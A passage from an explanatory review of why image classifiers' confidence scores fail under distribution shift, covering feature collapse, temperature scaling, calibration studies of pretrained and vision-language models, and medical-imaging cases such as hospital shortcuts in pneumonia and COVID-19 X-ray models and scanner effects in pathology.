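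Hein and colleagues designed a training method as a remedy, and its results are further evidence that ordinary photographs pose a different problem. They trained the CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. Average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on ordinary noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. It stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes.

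Unfamiliar photographs also tend to produce weaker features than familiar ones, whereas moving outward along a ray makes features stronger. A convolutional filter gives its largest output when an image patch matches the pattern it learned, and an unfamiliar image usually contains fewer matches. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) that this is why softmax confidence works better as a warning than its critics expect. In one test, they trained a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9-by-9 grids of black or white pixels, then showed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence all somewhat resembled digits.

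Pearce and colleagues estimated why softmax confidence sometimes fails to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image collections and used its softmax confidence to separate that collection from the other four. This averaged an AUROC of 88.4%. A second score, which measured how unusual an image's features were compared with those of the training images, averaged 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to softmax, partly because it gave some unfamiliar images even higher confidence than the training images. They attribute the 7.4 points remaining below 100% to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have the same features. The 7.4 points may overstate the effect of overlap, since a better measure of unusual features could have recovered some of them.

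Overlap almost disappeared in tests that started from a network already trained on ImageNet, but those tests used different collections, such as satellite images and flowers, which may have been easier to tell apart.

### Training discards what does not separate the classes

An invented example shows how overlap arises. A skin-lesion classifier receives two measurements of each lesion: u, the irregularity of its outline, and v, how blue it is. In the training images, benign lesions have an average u of −2 and malignant ones an average of 2. Blueness averages 0 in both classes and has no relation to the diagnosis. Within each class, both measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes are equally common.

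Bayes' rule gives the best possible gap between the malignant and benign logits:

g = 4u + 0 · v

Ignoring blueness does not reduce the model's accuracy on such images, which is 97.7%. Then a new clinic sends images of a smooth-edged, deep blue type of melanoma that was missing from the training set.

| Lesion | u | v | Gap g | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benign | −2 | 0 | −8 | Benign | 0.9997 |
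| Borderline | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | Malignant | 0.73 |
| New type of melanoma | −2 | 10 | −8 | Benign (wrong) | 0.9997 |
| Extremely smooth | −6 | 0 | −24 | Benign | Above 0.9999999 |

The new melanoma is ten standard deviations away from the typical benign lesion but gets exactly the same confidence, so any threshold that accepts typical benign lesions will accept this error too. The melanoma has moved in the direction that the model ignores, which can happen without any measurement exceeding its physical limits. This is pure covariate shift, because a doctor would call the melanoma malignant at either clinic. The last row shows the effect in the theorem, since that lesion has moved outward in the direction that the model uses.

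A trained network might keep a small weight on v, left over from its random starting values. If that weight were 0.3, the gap for the new melanoma would be −5 and the confidence in "benign" would be 0.993. If it were −0.3, the gap would be −11 and the confidence would be 0.99998, and neither confidence would prompt anyone to check the answer.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, produced a similar effect in a real network. They trained it to separate two clusters of points in a plane, and it squeezed the plane almost onto a single line. A point from an unrelated part of the plane landed on top of one of the clusters, which they call feature collapse.

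This also happens with photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A feature such as fur would be enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, but dogs have fur too. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a score based on distance from the training features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

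The effect may be worse when all the training images come from one narrow source, as they often do in medicine. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an idealised learner that keeps as little information about the image as it can while still predicting the label. If every training image shows colon tissue under a microscope, the features that identify colon tissue are the same in every image and don't help to predict the label, so the learner discards them. Real networks do not compress images this completely, and the study did not measure the lost information directly. In its experiments, however, a softmax alarm on a colon-tissue classifier, set to catch 95% of unrelated images, also flagged an average of 53% of ordinary colon images.

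The features of a class can also move closer together in the directions that the network keeps. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class converge on a single point as training continues, and the last layer's weights line up with those points. An unfamiliar image whose features land near such a point will get about the same confidence as images from that class. This is a limiting case, and the clusters in the networks Pearce and colleagues plotted had not shrunk to points.

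A better score could recover the lost information only if it is computed from a layer where that information is still present. If two images have identical features, no score computed from those features can separate them, as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains. But the difference may still be present in the features and disappear only in the last layer. In the lesion example, blueness could be a feature with a weight of zero in both logits.

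*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that small last-layer weights often discard information that would help a model recognise unknown classes. Its method uses the features both before and after the last layer's weights multiply them, and it recognised unknown classes better than earlier methods. This suggests that the last layer does discard some useful information.

### Why training pushes confidence up

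When a model discards features, it can give an unfamiliar image the same confidence as an image of a familiar class. Training also tends to make that confidence too high. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for each image, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a two-class model's raw score (logit) for the correct class is 2 higher than for the other class on every training image, the loss is 0.127 per image. Tripling the last layer's weights and biases raises the lead to 6 and cuts the loss to 0.0025 without changing any of the model's answers. A larger multiple would cut the loss further, so no finite scale minimizes it.

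Wrong answers on the training images would limit this growth, because a larger gap increases the loss on each of them. If the model were wrong on 5% of its training images and had the same gap on all of them, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 2.94. That gap gives a confidence of 0.95, so the model would be calibrated. But a large network can classify almost all its training images correctly, including those it has memorised. Its confidence then keeps rising towards 1, even if it gets only 95% of new images right.

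*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the same images got worse, which means it was giving more right answers but less accurate probabilities. Networks in the experiments were more overconfident when they were deeper, wider, or trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these choices cause the overconfidence, but the pattern fits the explanation above.

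### Temperature scaling works for the source it was fitted on

Guo and colleagues also popularised a simple correction called temperature scaling. After training, developers divide all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images not used in training. With T = 3, logits of 6 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.998 to 0.88. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's answers do not change.

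Guo and colleagues measured the benefit of temperature scaling with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by confidence, found the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, weighted by group size. Temperature scaling reduced the error from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

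These results assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training images, the images used to choose the temperature T, and the test images all come from the same distribution. Suppose that a two-class model has a logit gap of 6 on every image and is right 88% of the time at its first hospital. A temperature of 3 calibrates it there, giving a confidence of 0.88. At a second hospital the gap is still 6, so its confidence is still 0.88, but only 70% of its answers are right. The correct temperature for the second hospital would be about 7.1, but finding it requires labelled images from that hospital.

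Even the right temperature would not pick out the blue melanoma, because dividing the logits by T changes the confidence for the melanoma and for a typical benign lesion by the same amount. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the confidences, so it cannot improve their AUROC for detecting errors. The theorem also still applies, because for any fixed T the gap along a ray grows more slowly but still without limit.

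### How calibration held up in a 2019 comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested temperature scaling and several alternatives on images that differed more and more from the training data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They then applied 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions at five intensities each, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

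One alternative was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starting points. Another was dropout, which switched off random parts of a single network and averaged the results of many runs. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, across the 80 damaged versions. The worst quarter of these versions had errors above the upper quartile.

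| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method became less well calibrated as the damage increased. Temperature scaling still helped, but much less when the damage was severe. On CIFAR-10, it removed more than 60% of the median calibration error but less than 40% of the error at the upper quartile. Ensembles stayed the best calibrated, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. The ensembles' size was probably not the reason, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy damage.

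A method that learns a probability distribution over the network's weights did better than ensembles on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. The networks they tested were small by current standards, and many newer models are better calibrated on shifted images.

Ensembles help when their members disagree. If five networks give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and five give it 0.05, the average is 0.50, and a confidence threshold will flag the answer. Retrained copies of a network disagree more on unfamiliar images, as D'Amour and colleagues found with ObjectNet. But when the training data lead every copy to ignore the same feature, the copies will tend to make the same mistake. Ten lesion classifiers with weights on blueness anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3 would all classify the new melanoma as benign, with an average confidence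 above 0.99.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that more data from the same source can make this problem worse. As the training set grows, fewer models fit it, and those that do disagree less on all images, including unfamiliar ones. They tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a method that estimates how uncertain the last layer's weights are. With more training images, the estimated uncertainty shrank and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it did hardly better than a single ordinary model.

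## Are large pretrained models less overconfident on shifted images?

The networks that Ovadia and colleagues compared in 2019 each learned one task from one collection of images. Developers now usually start with a model already trained on millions of other images and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own images. Recent models are much less overconfident than older ones on shifted web photographs. The improvement is smaller or absent on medical and satellite images, and even well-calibrated models still make mistakes with high confidence.

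### Expected calibration error

Most of the evidence uses the expected calibration error, or ECE, the measure that Guo and colleagues used to test temperature scaling. For N answers in groups of similar confidence (typically 15 groups), where group m has n_m answers with average confidence conf_m and accuracy acc_m, the formula is

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Suppose 600 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while another 400 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 70% are right. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Both gaps add to the ECE, which is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. They nearly cancel in the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy, or 0.81 − 0.82 = −0.01. A high ECE can therefore come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

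### Newer models start out underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, with confidence that was too low. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the Vision Transformer.

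The researchers then tested all six on 95 damaged versions of ImageNet, on ImageNetV2, and on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 difficult photographs. As the damage got worse, every model lost accuracy, while ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNetV2, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, the older models became extremely overconfident, while the newer ones stayed about as well calibrated as before. The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair to ResNet, because the dataset was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

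The newer models' ECE can fall under shift without the models getting better at judging their own answers. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on familiar photographs, and 76% accuracy and 72% confidence on harder ones. Its confidence has dropped only half as far as its accuracy, yet the gap between them has shrunk from 9 points to 4. Hekler and colleagues found that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the models. The increase was smaller in the newer models, whose confidence started below their accuracy.

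For the same reason, correcting the underconfidence can worsen calibration on shifted images. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of damage and by 3.4 points at the fifth. Under severe shift, the newer models still had a lower ECE than the older ones after both were recalibrated, so their initial underconfidence does not fully explain their advantage.

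The cause of this advantage is unclear from the comparison. All three newer models were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes, but so was the older Vision Transformer. The models also differ in design and in training methods that discourage high confidence.

### Fine-tuning against training from scratch

A larger study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence about pretraining. It covers 420 classifiers trained on eight tasks. Most of the shifts were of kinds that occur in practice, including new mammography scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital, retinal photographs from other countries, differently stained tissue slides and wildlife cameras in new places. Some classifiers started from random weights and others from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2,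 which are large models trained on broad collections of data for use in many tasks.

The fine-tuned foundation models were much better calibrated on shifted images, whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. The same Vision Transformer design was better calibrated when it started from DINOv2's weights than from random ones, so size does not explain the result. Among models trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

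ECE depends on how one groups the answers and is unreliable for small test sets, so Roschewitz and colleagues also used the Brier score. For each image, this score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It doesn't require grouping the answers, but it also improves when a model gets more answers right. The foundation models did better on both measures.

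For a single model, the most consistent correction was a small change to temperature scaling. Developers add photographs of unrelated textures, such as fabric or bark, to the labelled images used to fit the temperature. They add about one texture for every ten labelled images and set its target to equal probability for every class. Confident predictions on textures then increase the loss, so the fitted temperature tends to be higher. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures, and it worked at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data. On several tasks it also made calibration worse on familiar images, which is hard to avoid because temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every image.

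Averaging three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. Calibrating each model before averaging worked better under shift, while averaging before calibrating worked better on most familiar test sets. Adding texture photographs often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence where the models disagree.

Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning several foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each, and averaging their probabilities. A developer who can use only one model should add the unrelated images. Two training methods that discourage extreme probabilities, label smoothing and entropy regularisation, also help when combined, but they bring no consistent benefit if the developer recalibrates afterwards.

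A pretrained model can be better calibrated than one trained from scratch and still be poorly calibrated. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet, to classify tissue slides. With ordinary training, the models' ECE was 5% to 11% on the validation slides and 16% to 18% on slides from a different hospital.

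### Models that answer questions about images

Some vision-language models, which take both images and text, are well calibrated on average when they classify shifted web images. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that one such model, with no further training, had an average ECE of 3.9% across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, sketches and artistic pictures. Results are worse for models that answer questions about damaged images.

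Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with the original image and with 95 damaged versions of it, covering 19 kinds of damage at five levels each. They measured two changes in the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options.

The first is a change in decisiveness, measured by entropy on a scale from 0, where one option has all the probability, to 1, where all options are equally likely. The second is a change in the mismatch between confidence and correctness, which is 1 minus the confidence for a right answer and the confidence itself for a wrong one. If a model goes from a right answer at 0.90 confidence to a wrong one at 0.80, its mismatch rises from 0.10 to 0.80, although it is almost as decisive as before.

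| Original image | Damaged image | Share of cases | Change in entropy | Change in mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +0.029 | +0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 | +0.679 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | +0.012 | −0.516 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 | −0.006 |

Damaging the images hardly changed the models' confidence when it did not change whether they were right. The first row implies that average confidence fell by 1.9 points when the models stayed right, and the last row implies that it fell by 0.6 points when they stayed wrong.

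The second row contains the errors that the damage caused. For these errors, the change in mismatch equals the old confidence plus the new confidence minus 1, so the two confidences add up to 1.679 on average. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, the new wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 0.68. The models became less decisive in these cases, but not enough to match the loss of accuracy.

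These shares do not measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use. Sui and colleagues picked the 849 questions from a pool of 4,000 partly because damage tended to change three small models' answers to them. They also use the option probabilities to compare a model with itself, not as calibrated probabilities. Much stronger models have since appeared, and closed models often do not provide the option scores this analysis needs.

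On some tasks, a model can be almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, answered 2,000 questions about everyday photographs with an average confidence of 0.999, an accuracy of 55.6% and an ECE of 44.3%. Every answer had a confidence of at least 0.90, so a threshold at that level would have accepted all the errors. Part of the problem may be that the confidence score comes from the probabilities of the words in very short answers, which can be close to 1 whether or not the answer is reliable.

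### A test on satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on images from the same field as the task reduces overconfidence on shifted images. They compared eight models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one baseline with random filters. They left each model unchanged and trained only a new last layer on four satellite-image classification tasks, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

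| Test images | ECE, satellite pretraining | ECE, photograph pretraining | Average accuracy, all 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 3.4% | 3.8% | 84% |
| Cloud, level 3 of 5 | 40% | 24% | 34% |
| Cloud, level 5 | 56% | 39% | 15% |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 69% | 43% | 15% |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 17% | 7% | 66% |

The two groups were equally well calibrated on undamaged images, but the satellite models had higher average ECE under every kind and level of damage. Almost all the models became overconfident. At the highest level, cloud covers the whole image and may hide most of the information needed for a correct answer, but a calibrated model would have low confidence in that case.

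Lehmann and colleagues found a possible explanation in the features. They measured how similar the arrangement of the images' features remained after damage to the images, with 1 meaning no change. The satellite models averaged 0.82 and the photograph models 0.61, although the satellite models' features had lost just as much of the information needed for the task. If a cloudy image still produces features like those of a clear one, the last layer will tend to give it similar confidence. However, one satellite model, Panopticon, also had stable features but made the fewest confident errors of this kind. The two groups also differ in design, size and training methods. For example, pretraining for photograph models often includes blurred images, which could account for part of the gap.

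Temperature scaling on undamaged images made almost no difference under cloud. At level 3, the satellite models' average ECE went from 40.0% to 40.3%. Ensembles helped somewhat, though all their members shared the same pretrained features. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on undamaged images. The study did not test fully fine-tuned models, which might behave differently.

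A developer also cannot safely choose a model by its calibration on familiar images. In the satellite tests, the ranking of the 16 models by ECE on undamaged images was almost unrelated to their ranking under level-3 cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). *MVC-Bench* (2026) describes a similar problem with medical vision-language models. For most of the models tested on retinal images, the ranking of seven calibration methods on familiar data was unrelated or inversely related to their ranking on data from elsewhere.

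### Low calibration error with confident mistakes

Improving calibration can add silent errors, because calibration does not show which answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 images with a confidence of 0.85 and gets 950 right, so its ECE is 10%. A hospital that only accepts answers with a confidence of 0.90 or above sends every image to a radiologist. Temperature scaling then raises the confidence to 0.95 and cuts the ECE to zero. As a result, the hospital accepts all 1,000 answers, including 50 silent errors.

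A model can have a low ECE and still be confident in its wrong answers. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one large collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of only 2.2% on the new images, but its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.83. ECE can stay low because the right answers greatly outnumber the wrong ones. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, which a program had extracted from radiology reports.

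The networks were underconfident on the 202 familiar images used for calibration, so temperature scaling raised their confidence. On the new X-rays, average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and disease, while ECE barely changed. Confidence in wrong answers had to rise, because with two possible answers a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer. Temperature scaling does not change how the answers rank by confidence, so a hospital could offset the rise by raising its threshold for accepting answers, but would accept more errors if it kept the old one.

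### From web photographs to scanners and vehicle cameras

The good results on ImageNet may depend on how closely the test photographs resemble the pretraining images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, ResNet and the Vision Transformer on four medical tasks, some with very few images (the breast ultrasound set had 780). When they damaged images of skin lesions, ECE rose along with the error rate in all four models, including the two newer ones whose ECE had fallen on damaged ImageNet photographs. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from training, particularly on vast numbers of similar images, rather than from the models' design. The result fits that view, but the skin-lesion models were also fine-tuned differently from the ImageNet ones.

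Pretraining on medical images may help. Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, found that models pretrained on unlabeled medical images were usually better calibrated on medical tasks than models pretrained on general images, and that recalibration did not close the gap. But they did not test shifted images, and good calibration on familiar images can disappear under shift, as it did with the satellite models.

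The evidence for vehicle cameras is more indirect still, because none of these classifier comparisons used vehicle images. Driving models also usually have to locate objects or label every pixel rather than classify the whole image. The closest result comes from Lehmann and colleagues, who also trained models to label each pixel of a satellite image. Compared with undamaged images, the strongest motion blur multiplied the ECE of these labels by an average of 4.8 for models pretrained on satellite images and 3.5 for models pretrained on ordinary photographs.

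## What silent errors has shift caused in medical imaging?

Researchers have documented many medical models that did worse at a new hospital or on a new scanner. Nearly all of the evidence comes from retrospective tests, in which researchers run a model on stored images with known diagnoses, so the answers don't affect any patient's care. In these tests, researchers rarely checked whether a confidence score would have caught the errors. The tests mostly show that a hospital relying on the developer's own test results would have had no warning of the drop in performance.

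### Pneumonia models and the hospitals behind the images

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, and tested them on new patients. The table gives the AUROC for detecting pneumonia.

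| Training images | New patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The drops between NIH and Mount Sinai were too large to be chance, and so was the combined model's drop in Indiana. The smaller drops in Indiana could be chance, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

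The combined model's AUROC of 0.931 was also misleading, because the same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. In nearly three-quarters of random pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.861.

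A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray was a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors on 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model trained and used at one hospital could learn a shortcut of this kind.

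A network can recognize the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia models did. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, new patients from both | AUROC, Indiana |
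|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the usual kind of test, but it did no better in Indiana. The models with unequal rates may even have done worse there, though the confidence intervals for Indiana overlap.

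Several kinds of shift were present. Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai, which is label shift. Cases there were labeled positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, which is concept shift. The scanners and image processing also differed. These differences distorted the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking. In a plot of actual risk against predicted risk, accurate probabilities have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH patients and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai patients.

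### COVID-19 models trained on mismatched collections

In 2020, many groups trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections to predict the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. They used methods that show which parts of an image influence a model's answer, and found that several published models depended on features unrelated to the disease. These included text markers on the X-ray and the patient's position, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three worked. The models looked accurate on images from their own collections but failed on images from new hospitals.

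Later work found such shortcuts in a widely shared dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, that property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the classes in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals assembled. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

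DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube, and a model that detects tubes would do well on stored X-rays from any hospital with the same practice. In an emergency department, it could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

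A model's accuracy can also differ between two sets of images from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 model had an AUROC of 0.76 on X-rays collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set that ran to January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time may not fully explain the difference.

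### Three models on the same tumour slides

The Camelyon17 benchmark contains small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to identify which patches contain tumour. The slides come from five hospitals with different stains and scanners. Half of the patches in each test set contain tumour, so a change in how common tumours are cannot explain a drop in accuracy, and the shift is mainly covariate shift.

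Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) included Camelyon17 in *WILDS*, a set of tests built from real shifts. They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, on 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals. Its average accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from those hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs that differed only in their random seed. The 93.2% may be somewhat high, because those patches came from the same slides as the training patches.

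Other models have given very different results on the same two unseen hospitals. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on the same training patches. They report its sensitivity (the share of tumour patches it detects) and specificity (the share of normal patches it clears) as a single number. With equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, that number implies an accuracy of about 93% at both hospitals.

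In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model already trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. They used it without further training and compared each unseen hospital with the three original ones.

| Model | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 84.9% accuracy | 70.3% accuracy |
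| ResNet-50 | 93% accuracy | 93% accuracy |
| PathGen-CLIP | AUROC lower by 0.23 to 0.25 | AUROC higher by 0.03 to 0.06 |

The DenseNet did worst at the fifth hospital, where PathGen-CLIP did slightly better than usual. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the model as well as the images, and good results from one model on a scanner do not show that another model is safe to use with it.

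PathGen-CLIP's confidence moved in the right direction at both hospitals. Guan and Zhou measured it as twice the average distance between the predicted tumour probability and 0.5. At the fourth hospital, this index fell by 0.05 to 0.06, so average confidence fell by only about 3 percentage points while the AUROC dropped by about 0.24. At the fifth hospital, the index rose by 0.09 to 0.12. A monitor could use this index to compare large batches of images, but a doctor looking at a single answer would hardly notice a difference of 3 points. The evidence is also thin, because Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each hospital, and all the batches from one hospital share the same scanner and staining. The study therefore amounts to two comparisons.

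### Do pathology foundation models encode the scanner?

Pathology laboratories increasingly build their classifiers on foundation models trained on very large collections of slides, in the hope that these models represent the tissue and not the equipment. Akebli and Della Mea (2026) tested ten such models in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*. They left each foundation model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its features.

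On one task, deciding whether a slide of bowel tissue contained a tumour, all ten models did almost perfectly, and an unseen hospital or scanner changed the AUROC by at most 1 point. The other, harder task was to sort patches of breast tissue into four types, using 583 slides from five centres and seven scanner models. When the test slides came from a scanner missing from the classifier's training data, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 10.9 points, depending on the foundation model, while AUROC fell by only 1.7 to 3.7.

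The most common new error was labeling non-invasive tissue as invasive. A pathologist needs this distinction to judge how far a breast cancer has progressed and how to treat it. The table shows how often the classifier made this error with Virchow2, the most robust of the ten models overall, and with Phikon-v2, one of the least robust.

| Test slides | Virchow2 | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar centres and scanners | 2.8% | 3.9% |
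| Unseen centre | 8.2% | 24.4% |
| Unseen scanner | 14.1% | 30.4% |

Akebli and Della Mea then plotted the two models' features in two dimensions, using equal numbers of patches from each scanner and tissue type. Phikon-v2's features formed clusters by scanner, while Virchow2's were more mixed. This suggests that Phikon-v2 encodes the scanner more strongly than Virchow2 does, although such plots can distort distances and the comparison covers only two models. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Some of the breast slides came from a public archive that may also have supplied training images for the foundation models, so results could be worse on slides the models had not seen.

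### How a fixed threshold fails while AUROC stays the same

In breast screening, a model gives each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a score, and the clinic recalls women for further tests if their score is above a threshold. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either, but more women are above the threshold.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer. Scores average 0 for healthy women and 3 for women with cancer, and are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.983. The clinic sets its threshold at 1.645, so it recalls 5% of healthy women.

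| Scanner | AUROC | Healthy women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.983 | 496 | 73 | 7 | 5.7% |
| New, all scores 1 higher | 0.983 | 2,574 | 79 | 1 | 26.5% |
| New, all scores 1 lower | 0.983 | 41 | 51 | 29 | 0.9% |

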